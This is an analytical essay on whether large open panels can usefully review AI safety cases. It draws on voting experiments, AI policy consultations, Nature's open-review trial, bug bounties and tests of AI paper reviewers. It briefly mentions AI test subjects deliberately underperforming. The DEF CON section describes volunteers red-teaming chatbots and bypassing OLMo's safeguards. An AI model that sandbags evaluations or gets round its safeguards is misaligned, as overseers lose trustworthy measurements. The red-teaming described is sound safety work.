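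| Task | Material needed | Work before the first useful result | Example from these reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting undefined terms and unclear scope | The published case | Minutes to hours | No definition of "severe harm" |
| Checking the logic | The published case and some training | Hours for one branch | A prompt can supply awareness that the model lacks |
| Checking cited sources | The case and the works it cites | An hour or more for each source | Two works that set no minimum level of awareness |
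| Comparing and weighing published tests | Test descriptions and results | Hours to days | Nine of 11 tests alike; five survey answers that were positive at first |
| Rerunning published tests | Test code, the model and computing power | Days to weeks | The possible shortage of resources in the RNA test |
| Inspecting private evidence | The developer's permission | Weeks, and often impossible | The employee who never answered directly |

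The first task comes closest to the favourable condition in Martinelli's model, where the first bit of accuracy takes almost no effort. Even reading only the top claim and looking for a definition of "severe harm" is useful. Checking the logic and sources takes more preparation, but volunteers can divide the work. One person might check a single citation and another a single step of the argument, as long as an organiser records who is doing what.

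Rerunning a test seems to fit the all-or-nothing models better. DeepMind had made its tests public, but a volunteer would still have to set them up, get access to the right version of the AI model and pay for computing. Barrett and colleagues do not list rerunning the tests among their steps, even though they had four person-months.

Most volunteers cannot meet the conditions for seeing private evidence. METR had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication in both 2026 reviews. It did not, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. A developer could not realistically make the same arrangement with 1,001 strangers.

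Publishing more information would help, but only up to a point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) calls for more transparency about chemical and biological tests in areas where reporting is still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publication alone cannot be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them.

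A disclosure by Anthropic in August 2026 illustrates the limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Volunteers could hardly have discovered the lapse by reading the published descriptions of the filters, however carefully.

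Barrett and colleagues support open review with these limits in mind. They want developers to publish the argument's structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds, and at least part of the evidence. Trusted reviewers would see the rest under controlled access, and would ideally run tests and inspect records themselves. The team also says a review needs structure and expertise. Its support for open review is the informed opinion of six qualified people working to a plan, not an experimental result.

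### Flaws in the argument and dangers in the system

Low-effort reading mostly finds flaws in an argument, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. METR found serious problems with Anthropic's survey and still agreed that the risk was very low. The readers of the Mythos 5.1 card reached a similar position. The voting models, however, rest on the assumption that studying a case makes a reviewer more likely to be right about whether its top claim is true.

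If nearly all safety cases have the same obvious flaws, a reviewer learns little about the system by finding one. Suppose that half of all top claims are true, and that an undefined term appears in 90% of cases with a false top claim and 80% of cases with a true one. A reviewer who rejects every case with an undefined term and approves the rest would be right only 55% of the time. Adding reviewers would not help, because they would all find the same undefined term and cast the same vote.

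A quick reading is more valuable if reviewers are deciding whether the developer has made its case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so one serious defeater is reason enough to send the case back, and a volunteer can find one in an afternoon. Approval takes much longer to justify because the reviewer has to be satisfied with every step the conclusion depends on, including those that rest on private evidence.

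An organiser would learn more by asking separately whether the argument is adequate and whether the system is safe enough. On Opus 4.6 and automated research, METR judged the argument inadequate but the system safe enough. It could not have expressed both judgments on a ballot with only "approve" and "reject".

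## Whether people free-ride as much as the models predict

The models predict that if reviewers are purely self-interested, hardly anyone on a large panel will spend weeks on a safety case. Economists have tested this kind of prediction in laboratory experiments where participants could pay a few cents for information about coloured balls before voting. Participants usually bought more information than the models predict, but many voted without learning anything.

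### Groups of three, seven and thirteen

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the fixed-cost model on 368 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer gave each group a red or a blue jar with equal probability, and the group voted on which one it had. Before voting, each member could pay to draw a ball and see its colour in private. In most sessions, seven of the ten balls matched the jar. In the others all ten did, so a single draw revealed the jar's colour. If the majority was right, every member earned 100 points, worth $1. Each session lasted 25 rounds, and after each round the members learned how many of them had paid.

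| Accuracy of a draw | Cost in points | Group size | Predicted to buy | Bought | Group predicted right | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 100% | 69.5% | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| 70% | 5 | 7 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| 70% | 8 | 3 | 100% | 58.2% | 78.4% | 64.5% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0% | 51.4% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 8 | 13 | 0% | 46.3% | 50% | 76% |
| 70% | 25 | 3 | 0% | 27.2% | 50% | 56% |
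| 100% | 8 | 3 | 82.5% | 81.5% | 97.8% | 99% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 44.7% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 95% |

When information cost 8 and was 70% accurate, about half the participants bought it at every group size. Larger groups therefore made more accurate decisions, although the models predicted they would do no better than a coin toss. The fall in buying from 58% to 46% was not statistically significant, but the rise in group accuracy between groups of three and thirteen was.

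Generosity alone doesn't explain the participants' behavior, because in groups of three, where buying was in each member's own interest, they didn't buy 42% of the time. They responded to group size in the predicted direction, but far more weakly than predicted.

When a draw revealed the truth for certain, behaviour came much closer to the prediction. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that free-riding may be easier to understand when there is no noise. Another reason they give is that if the model predicts that nobody buys, every mistake counts as buying too much, whereas if it predicts a 45% rate of buying, mistakes in the two directions partly cancel out.

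Participants who bought more than was in their own interest lost very little. In a group of 13 where 46% buy, a draw costs 8 points and raises the buyer's own expected earnings by about 3.7, a net loss of about four cents. It raises the group's combined expected earnings by about 48 points.

The guessers' votes reduced that benefit. On average, six of the 13 members bought a draw. Six informed votes alone would be right about 84% of the time, but the full groups were right 76% of the time.

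### Votes from people who had learned nothing

Those guessers had to vote, as did everyone else. *The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2013) compared compulsory voting with a rule that let people abstain. The 220 participants, students in Cologne, worked in groups of three or seven. Information was right 75% of the time and cost an eighth of what a member earned from a right decision.

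| | Bought information | Group right |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory voting, groups of 3 | 47% | 68.8% |
| Compulsory voting, groups of 7 | 38% | 69.0% |
| Voluntary voting, groups of 3 | 35% | 62.0% |
| Voluntary voting, groups of 7 | 27% | 66.0% |

Compulsory voting led more people to buy information, since anyone who had to guess risked cancelling out a better-informed vote. Nobody in a compulsory group of seven would have bought information if all the members were self-interested and made no errors, so these students also bought more than predicted.

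Even so, these results are much less encouraging for large groups than the Pittsburgh results. Groups of seven bought nearly twice as much information in total as groups of three but were hardly more accurate. A single member who bought information and decided alone would have been right 75% of the time, and all four kinds of group did worse than that.

Part of the reason is that people voted when they should have abstained. Participants who had bought no information and were free to abstain still voted about 40% of the time, and more than half of all participants did this at least once. Großer and Seebauer calculated that if they had all abstained, accuracy in the groups of seven where voting was voluntary would have been 8.4 percentage points higher.

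Some participants may not have realised that a random vote does harm. However, uninformed voting did not fall consistently as they gained experience, and Großer and Seebauer suspect that some knew the risk. They may have voted anyway because the others could see from an abstention that somebody had not done the work, and might then do less themselves. They may also have been proud of voting. A volunteer who has publicly joined a safety-case panel could feel similar pressure to submit a verdict.

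In *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (2020), Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues compared majority rule with unanimity. People were more likely to buy information under majority rule, as the theory predicts. This is another reason to doubt that requiring unanimous approval makes reviewers careful. Many people again voted without information, and those who did were also less likely to buy it.

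People with a little information can make the opposite mistake and abstain when their vote would help. In *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited*, Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues (2024) let each group member choose between a source that was right 90% of the time and a weaker one that left them with more money. When members could not see what the others had learned, many of those with the weaker source abstained, and their groups did worse than groups that shared more information. Members of an open panel who cannot see one another's work may therefore overestimate or underestimate the value of adding their own verdict.

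### When the group asks for the vote

*Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018) found the highest levels of effort. In the experiment, 168 students in Vienna played citizens of a town choosing the better of two construction companies. They worked in fixed groups of seven, and a right choice was worth €25 to each member. Information was right 60% of the time. The experimenters paid out one of the 24 rounds, chosen at random.

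In half of the groups, members first decided whether to hold a vote. If at least four of the seven signed a petition, the group voted. Otherwise a computerised mayor, whose accuracy everyone knew, made the choice. In the other half, the experimenters imposed the decision method and matched each group to a petition group so that both faced the same costs in the same order.

| Cost of information | Highest share predicted to buy | Bought when the vote was imposed | Bought after a successful petition |
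|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 100% | 76% | 91% |
| €0.90 | 43% | 65% | 78% |
| €1.70 | 14% | 55% | 71% |

Across all three prices of information, 79% of people bought it after a successful petition, compared with 65% when the vote was imposed. The petition increased purchases more than cutting the price by €1 would have.

Every group with a choice asked to vote when the mayor was right 60% of the time, so the petition's effect did not arise because keener groups were more likely to ask. When the mayor was right 90% of the time, every group left the decision to the mayor, which was sensible because even seven informed members would have been right only 71% of the time.

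The petition seems to have worked partly by changing what people expected of each other. Members estimated how many of the other six would buy information. Of those who expected nobody else to buy, 14% bought it themselves, compared with 88% of those who expected everyone to. Free-riders would be less likely to buy when they expected others to. Mechtenberg and Tyran think many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they believe others will. They acknowledge that people who had already decided to buy may instead have assumed that others would do the same.

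Only about 10% of participants in Mechtenberg and Tyran's experiment voted uninformed. They report that the rate was about three times as high in Großer and Seebauer's comparable groups and about five times as high in those of Elbittar and colleagues. They attribute the difference to their instructions, which explained how a group benefits from combining its members' information. The task was also obviously a civic one, which may have encouraged participants to behave as they thought citizens should.

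Volunteers for an open review have also chosen to take part, so they may resemble the petition groups. But a member of a petition group knew that at least four of seven people had asked for the vote, while someone who joins a list of 1,000 strangers learns much less about whether the others plan to read the case.

### Why people buy more than the models predict

The reason for the extra buying matters because some motives would survive in a real review and others probably would not.

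Bhattacharya and colleagues first considered whether participants ignored the rest of the group and acted as if they were deciding alone. Someone deciding alone would always pay 8 points for a 70% accurate draw, because the draw would be worth 20 to them. But at that cost, only 42% of participants in groups of three bought a draw in every round, and 28% in groups of 13. Someone deciding alone would never pay 25 points, yet participants did so 27% of the time. Participants may instead have overestimated their influence. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which many voters greatly overestimated their chance of casting the deciding vote, although less so as they gained experience.

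There is also evidence that people take the group into account. Großer and Seebauer found that, under compulsory voting, participants who had not bought information in one round were less likely to buy it in the next if the others had voted heavily for the right answer. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, found that how much people valued information for a group decision, compared with a personal one, depended on how much the members disagreed, broadly as the paper's theory predicted.

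Simple error explains a surprising amount of this behavior. In a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake loses them more money. When it loses them only four cents, they make it nearly half the time. The model of Bhattacharya and colleagues uses one level of error for all the sessions with 70% accurate draws. At a cost of 8, it predicts buying rates of 53%, 46% and 43% in the three group sizes, close to the actual 58%, 51% and 46%. It also explains why groups of three bought too little.

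Error cannot explain the results from Vienna, though. In this model, people choose a losing option less than half the time, however careless they are. At the two higher costs, Mechtenberg and Tyran's participants bought information more than half the time, even though doing so lost them money on average.

Allowing for risk aversion as well as error improved the fit in the Pittsburgh experiment, and Bhattacharya and colleagues prefer this combined explanation. But risk aversion alone explains little. Without error, risk-averse participants would still buy nothing at a cost of 8 in groups of seven or 13. The estimated degree of risk aversion is also hard to believe outside the laboratory. Taken literally, it means a person would refuse a coin toss that might lose them $1, however much they could win.

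Biased beliefs better explain who votes without information, though they don't by themselves give anyone a reason to buy more of it. An earlier abstract of *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* proposes that some members start with a hunch about the answer, even when nothing supports it. A person who is 65% sure that the jar is red will happily vote red and see little point in paying for a ball that is right 70% of the time. Reviewers who trust or distrust a developer before opening its safety case are in a similar position.

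Even weak concern for others can give people a reason to buy. In a group of 13 at a cost of 8 points, buying is worthwhile for someone who values every other member's earnings a tenth as much as their own. In a group of three at a cost of 25, they would have to value those earnings about three quarters as much as their own. This motive should be stronger in larger groups, where more people benefit, but buying was slightly less common in the larger Pittsburgh groups, so generosity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

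The evidence on duty is thinner. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided mentioning voting so that they wouldn't arouse a sense of civic duty, and their participants still bought too much information. Mechtenberg and Tyran asked whether people have a duty to gather information before an election, and average agreement was 3.7 on a four-point scale. Because nearly everyone agreed, the answers can't explain much about who bought information. Willingness to return a favour to a stranger did predict buying, but contributions to a separate public-goods game did not. This fits conditional cooperation better than unconditional generosity.

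Inexperience may also play a part. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) reports a school-choice experiment, without voting, in which participants bought too much information at first, less as the rounds went on, and too little in some later rounds. They also had extensive training, which may explain why they bought less overall than people in other studies. Buying also fell over time in Großer and Seebauer's experiment, but in the Pittsburgh groups of 13 it fell only from 47% in the first half to 45% in the second.

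These motives probably operate together. Martinelli and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Communication and Information in Games of Collective Decision*, a survey of such experiments, that voters' motives differ and may include concern for others, which makes it harder for any voter to work out their best response.

### From eight cents to several weeks

These groups had at most 13 members, and buying information took a click. Participants had already set the time aside, and after each round they found out whether their group had been right. A safety-case reviewer gives up evenings or working days, can stop halfway, and may never learn the answer.

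The costs in these experiments were also low compared with the benefits. Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case took about 16 weeks of work in total. A reviewer doing all of it would have to value a right decision at 200 weeks of their own time for the work to be equivalent to paying 8 points out of 100, or at 64 weeks for it to be equivalent to paying 25. Many volunteers probably value a right decision at less than 64 weeks, so their relative cost would be higher than any tested in these experiments. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the highest cost, 25 points, only in groups of three.

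If error is the main explanation, this difference matters. Großer and Seebauer proved that if people have any fixed tendency to make mistakes, a very large group is almost certain to be right, because a constant share of its members buys information by mistake. If the error model fitted to the Pittsburgh data is extended to a group of unlimited size, 37% would still pay 8 points and 16% would pay 25, but only about 4% would pay 50 and about one person in 700 would pay 100. Applying these figures to safety cases assumes that people are as careless with weeks of their time as they are with cents, but few people would spend a month on a safety case by mistake.

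People might still contribute out of conditional cooperation, curiosity or concern for the public when contributing demands more of them. Volunteers may well have more of these motives than students who came to earn about $24 for an hour. Nobody knows how many volunteers would finish a long review, and the laboratory results give no way to estimate it.

Group size may be less of an obstacle than cost. A large panel's accuracy holds steady if the share of members who study is inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size. At that rate, the share would have fallen from 58% in groups of three to 28% in groups of 13, but it fell only to 46%. If it kept falling at the same slow rate, almost a quarter of a panel of 1,001 would study the case, and the majority would nearly always be right. This estimate extrapolates a long way from three small group sizes, and it assumes that studying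 costs eight cents.

It also assumes that people who have not studied the case split evenly. In Großer and Seebauer's experiment, the options were called Blue and Yellow, and 54% of uninformed votes went to Blue for no apparent reason. Suppose 100 members of a panel of 1,001 study the question and are each right 70% of the time. If the other 901 split evenly on average, the panel is right about 90% of the time. If 54% of them favour Blue, the panel is right only about 15% of the time when the answer is Yellow, and 58% overall. A developer's well-written summary would probably sway uninformed reviewers by much more than four percentage points.

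## What open calls for review have produced

Open calls have drawn far larger groups than any of these laboratory experiments, for work that takes hours or days. Participants have commented on draft rules, assessed scientific papers, tried to make AI models fail and looked for bugs in software. No open call appears to have asked the public to judge a finished safety case. Organisers usually count sign-ups and submissions but hardly ever record how long anyone worked.

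### Public comment on AI rules

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how developers can follow them. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. According to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*, only eligible people and organisations who had signed up by 25 August could attend the first meeting. About 1,000 attended. More than two thirds were academics and individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% from companies that provide the models, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

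The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Each draft drew about one submission for every three participants. The share of participants who contributed is uncertain, since one submission may represent several people. Some participants submitted more than once, including Partnership on AI, which published *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

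The EU's AI Office later gave higher totals in a closing message: over 1,400 stakeholders and over 1,600 responses across three drafts. CEPIC, a picture-industry association, reproduced the message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first two drafts brought in 690 responses, so the third would have needed more than 900 to reach that total. The office may have included other kinds of feedback.

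One submission for every three participants is far more than the fixed-cost models predict for a group of 1,000. But many participants had a commercial or professional stake in the rules, so a change could benefit them personally. The counts also don't show how much study went into each submission, and participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft.

The drafters wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes". For example, the third draft dropped the second draft's preliminary performance indicators for measuring compliance. It is harder to tell whose comments led to the changes. The model providers had separate workshops, which CSIS expected to be the most relevant because the providers would have to carry out the measures. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, later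 argued that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the code. Both groups want stricter regulation, but a neutral observer had foreseen much the same imbalance. If the groups are right, a small minority of participants had a great deal of influence for reasons unrelated to how carefully anyone had read the draft.

The drafters did not have to follow the majority of commenters. Even one good comment might not be enough to change the draft, because the drafters also had to weigh objections from companies whose cooperation they needed.

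The White House drew many more people with a broader question. In February 2025, it asked what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 10,068 responses. Individuals sent 9,313 of them, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank IFP that used AI to process the responses. IFP found that over 90% of the individual submissions were extremely short, negative and without substance, and that about 95% concerned copyright. It identified 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. Its database lists 4,784 recommendations.

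*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) also used an AI model to sort the responses, and discarded only 485 for lacking meaningful policy input. IFP's figures imply that at least 8,300 lacked substance. The counts differ by thousands, probably because the analyses used different standards. Neither analysis measures informed review. Someone who writes "companies should pay artists before training on their work" has stated a clear policy, but may not have studied anything to write it.

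Copyright dominated the responses to the request, but the plan published in July 2025 made no recommendations about it. The request was more productive as a way to gather ideas than as a vote, though the most promising material came from about 7% of respondents.

A 1946 law requires American agencies to take public comments before a new regulation takes effect. The White House had only requested information, so the law did not require it to answer what people sent. Officials running other AI consultations have not been very responsive either. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared a US consultation on openly downloadable models with consultations on AI policy in Australia and Colombia. The three governments received 326, 510 and 73 comments, respectively. The paper found that officials did little to advertise the consultations, did not make sure people had the information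 they needed, and showed little sign of using the comments.

The mix of participants also varied widely. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, and academics sent 58% of the Colombian ones. A low turnout can still be useful, because a government may learn more from 73 well-informed comments than from 10,000 short ones. In California, a working group published a draft report on frontier AI in March 2025 and received just over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it.

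Commenters often supply knowledge they already had. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence cited in comments on AI regulation and found that over half of all commenters cited their own work. This fits the models in which a few people can inform themselves with very little effort. A researcher who has spent three years on a problem can write a useful comment in an evening. But people who cite themselves are promoting their own conclusions, and the paper warns that a small set of organisations could gain undue influence by repeatedly submitting their own evidence. Industry commenters cited mostly websites, and cited less evidence of every kind than every other group except individuals who offered little information.

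This suggests that a public consultation on a safety case can reach an engineer who already knows the pump controllers. It gives much less reason to expect that the invitation will lead anyone to start a week of new tests.

### Nature's trial of open peer review

In 2006, the journal *Nature* ran a trial that came close to a direct comparison of open and appointed review. From June to September, its editors invited researchers whose papers had passed an initial screening to post them online for public comment. The papers also went to two or more appointed referees, as usual. *Nature* advertised the trial on its home page, sent email alerts and approached groups of scientists who might be interested in particular papers.

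*Report of Nature's peer review trial* (Campbell, 2006) shows that authors agreed to take part for only 71 of the 1,369 papers. Of these papers, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 comments in total, more than half of them on eight papers. The site had about 5,600 page views a week, so there was roughly one comment for every 1,000 views. Over the same period, the appointed referees must have written at least 142 reports on the 71 papers.

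Editors rated the comments from 1 to 5, with a 5 for comments that directly influenced the decision beyond what the referees said. No comment received a 5, and only four received a 4. The average technical rating was 1.8, slightly below the rating for a reasonable comment with no useful information. Some comments dealt only with a paper's significance, which lowered the technical average. Editors reported that getting comments was like "pulling teeth", and none said that the comments had affected a decision.

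The authors were more positive. Of the 14 who received open comments and answered a survey, ten found the comments somewhat or very useful. A comment can help an author improve a paper without changing an editor's mind. Similarly, a volunteer might help a developer write a clearer safety case without affecting the release.

The response must have been poor mainly because scientists are less likely to review a paper when the request goes to everyone than when an editor asks them personally. Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since *Nature* was appealing to the scientific community from which it draws its referees, and anyone could read the posted papers in full.

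The neuroscientist David Schoppik, who replied to the report, supported the idea and read two of the papers hoping to comment, but gave up because finding something worthwhile to say would have taken too long. Schoppik thought more people would have contributed if a thorough public review had counted as much as two anonymous ones. This is close to Downs's reasoning about voters, since an unsolicited comment is unlikely to change the decision on a paper that already has referees.

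Schoppik is only one person, and the trial differed from ordinary review in other ways. Public commenters, unlike the anonymous referees, had to sign their names, and a young scientist might not want to criticise a senior colleague in public. Authors in very competitive fields mostly stayed out, partly for fear that rivals would use their results. The trial therefore shows that an open invitation produced little useful review among qualified people, but not how much of this was due to free-riding and how much to worries about reputation.

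### Volunteer red-teaming at DEF CON

Volunteers have been much keener to attack AI models than to comment on papers. In August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes the sessions. The organisers accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions (42%), according to slides titled *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

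If each volunteer used one full session, together they worked about 1,870 hours, or about 47 working weeks. That is nearly three times as long as the review of Google DeepMind's safety case took. But each session lasted only 50 minutes, which is not enough time to prepare a difficult test.

The event was a contest in which people earned points by completing set challenges, so anyone who left the work to others would have gained nothing. The contest also made the work more enjoyable and made clear what counted as success. Its main findings, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, were that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easily produced false statements. These findings are useful, but the organisers had chosen the kinds of failure in advance, so the number of separate discoveries is smaller than the 2,702 accepted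 submissions.

The 2024 event came much closer to reviewing a safety case. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, against the claims in its model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for the best single submission, likens a model card to a nutrition label. The organisers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, and participants had to submit evidence that the model did not meet them.

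*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports over two days. Unless some of them worked together, at least 295 submitted nothing. A panel of staff from the institute and its safety partner judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. They sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the model failed systematically.

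The coding assistant's reviewers could make the same mistake. A single harmful answer shows that the assistant can fail, but it doesn't contradict a claim that such failures are rare. To contradict that claim, a reviewer has to test many similar requests and count the failures.

Participants won $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund. One, a security engineer, earned 32% of that, or $2,350. The engineer first submitted single examples and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

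Many of the weak reports seem to have come from people who were willing to work but did not know what the panel needed. McGregor and colleagues say that DEF CON attendees were generally unfamiliar with this kind of evidence at first, but that several produced good reports by the end. The organisers had to run what was in effect a help desk, and they think the event would have failed without it. A $50 prize for interesting single examples kept people motivated but brought in so many similar submissions that the panel restricted it after the first day.

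One participant in the exercise, who had a background in policy research, noticed that the model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with invented details. The institute changed the card to rule out that use. Participants also bypassed the safeguards in ways the institute had not known about. While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the model to its safety filter more permissively than expected. Participants could see the resulting failures but lacked the system details that would have helped them find the cause.

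The model card changed because of a few good reports from the 2024 search for flaws, regardless of how many people found nothing. Such a search also leaves the organiser with a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues describe judging each flaw report as a small peer review, and some reports needed advice from legal experts. An earlier OpenAI contest for flaws in ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions with little publicity and only $20,000 in prizes, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). At an hour each, reading them would have taken one person about nine months of full-time work.

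### More bug hunters and more bugs

Software companies have much longer experience with open searches. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, used such programmes to test the "many eyes" argument. They collected the rewards from 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne and found that the number of bugs B grew with the number of researchers h approximately as

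B ∝ h^1.10

Doubling the number of researchers was therefore associated with about 2.14 times as many bugs found. In the volunteer's dilemma, the average number of people who do the work barely changes as the crowd grows. If large crowds had discouraged effort that strongly here, doubling the number of researchers would have uncovered almost no additional bugs.

The figures overstate the case for large crowds, though. The data cover only rewards, so they apparently leave out people who searched and found nothing. If so, every additional researcher in the data has by definition found at least one bug. Popular or badly written software may also attract more researchers and contain more bugs, in which case the crowd did not cause the difference. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no data on how long people spent searching.

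Their results on individuals are more informative. A few people found many bugs, but even they found only a limited number in any one programme. Among those who found the most, the number of bugs per person followed a power law with an exponent of 1.63. If the same power law held for everyone who found at least one bug, the top fifth of them would have found a little over half of the bugs.

Bug hunters had a financial incentive to search many programmes rather than study one in depth. Let k be the number of bugs that one person has found in a programme. The total reward grew approximately as k^1.40, but the chance of finding k bugs fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore fell as k^−0.45 and was only about a third as large at the tenth bug as at the first. Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff rose slightly with the number of bugs found.

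New programmes also drew attention away from existing ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. After a programme launched, its rate of discovery fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the rate in week 32 would be about a quarter of the rate in week one.

Safety cases may have the same problem if developers publish many of them, because volunteers could look for easy mistakes in each new case and move on before anyone has done the harder checks. Safety cases are also less suited to large crowds than software is in one respect. Large programs contain so many bugs that another researcher can nearly always find a new one. A safety case has far fewer places to look, so volunteers would more often repeat one another's work.

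Duplicate and invalid reports waste effort in bug bounties, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023). The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well a safety-case review has gone. An organiser would learn more from the number of distinct assumptions that someone competent has checked, including those found to be sound. Bounty programmes rarely pay for that information, because a researcher who searches thoroughly and finds no flaws has nothing to submit.

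### Why so many contributions are thin

Low-quality participation can look like free-riding, or leaving the work to others, when people actually lack the skill or material to do the work or mainly want to express a view.

Thousands of people wrote short comments on the AI Action Plan, mostly about the same issue, which suggests that they wanted officials to know how they felt. Studying AI policy would not have helped them do that. Free-riding explains these comments poorly, because someone who wanted to leave the work to others could have stayed silent. Some artists may also have had relevant knowledge of how AI had affected their income, even if they expressed it in two angry sentences.

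Inexperience better explains the rejected reports at DEF CON in 2024, because some people improved once the panel told them what it wanted. The *Nature* trial is the most likely case of free-riding, since qualified people had full access to the papers and knew that referees were already reading them. Even there, having to sign comments and getting no reward could explain much of the silence. The European figures don't show whether participants were free-riding. Those who sent nothing on a draft may have been, but they may also have spoken at meetings, agreed with the text or let a trade association write on their behalf. Relying on an association can be a sensible division of labour if it did read the draft.

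The three explanations predict different responses to changes that an organiser could make.

| Change | If people are free-riding | If they lack skill or access | If they want to express a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people share each task | They work longer | Little change | Little change |
| Training and fuller evidence | Little change in hours worked | They find more real flaws | Little change |
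| A separate place for general opinions | Little change | Little change | Fewer unstudied verdicts on the case |

Volunteers will often have more than one of these motives, and training may also encourage free-riders by making the work easier. Organisers could still learn a lot by asking volunteers about their relevant experience and how many others they expect to do a thorough review. With consent, they could also log which documents each person opens and for how long. Organisers usually ignore this information. Someone who spends six hours on the test results but misunderstands the statistics needs help with the statistics more than motivation.

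Only an experiment could show how much group size itself matters, because people who join large calls differ from those who join small ones. An organiser could take a safety case with known flaws, randomly assign volunteers to groups of five or to one group of 325, and tell them truthfully how many others had the same task. If 20% of people in the small groups and 12% in the large group finished checking the safety case, an experiment with 325 people in each condition would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 650 volunteers needed are fewer than a third of the number who took part at DEF CON in 2023.

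## Whether AI reviewers make open review cheap and reliable

Any of those 650 volunteers could now give the safety case to an AI model and get pages of criticism for less than a dollar. If the criticism is good, it removes much of the effort of becoming informed. In the fixed-cost model with 1,001 reviewers, cutting that effort from 8 points to 0.1 raised the majority's accuracy from 50% to about 96%. But that figure depends on each reviewer learning something independently, and people who consult the same few AI models may not.

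### What AI reviewers catch

There is little direct evidence on AI review of safety cases, which are a type of assurance case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that researchers had used language models to write assurance cases and suggest defeaters, but had not tried to automate the review. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the tools for finding defeaters as promising but limited in coverage and reliant on human judgement.

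Tests of AI reviewers on scientific papers are more recent and include detection rates. A paper's conclusions, like those of a safety case, rest on test results and cited work, but its reviewers rarely have to ask whether the test subject deliberately underperformed.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from slightly misquoted values to percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers and clean copies, which let the researchers count false alarms. The table shows the share of planted errors that some of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers.

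| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |

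Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It combines models from three companies, downloads the cited papers and checks calculations with code. Its advantage on citation errors disappeared in the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned the literature in training. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of all errors in those papers and Skepthical found 77%, not a significant difference. Most of the twelve AI reviewers had false-alarm rates below 10%.

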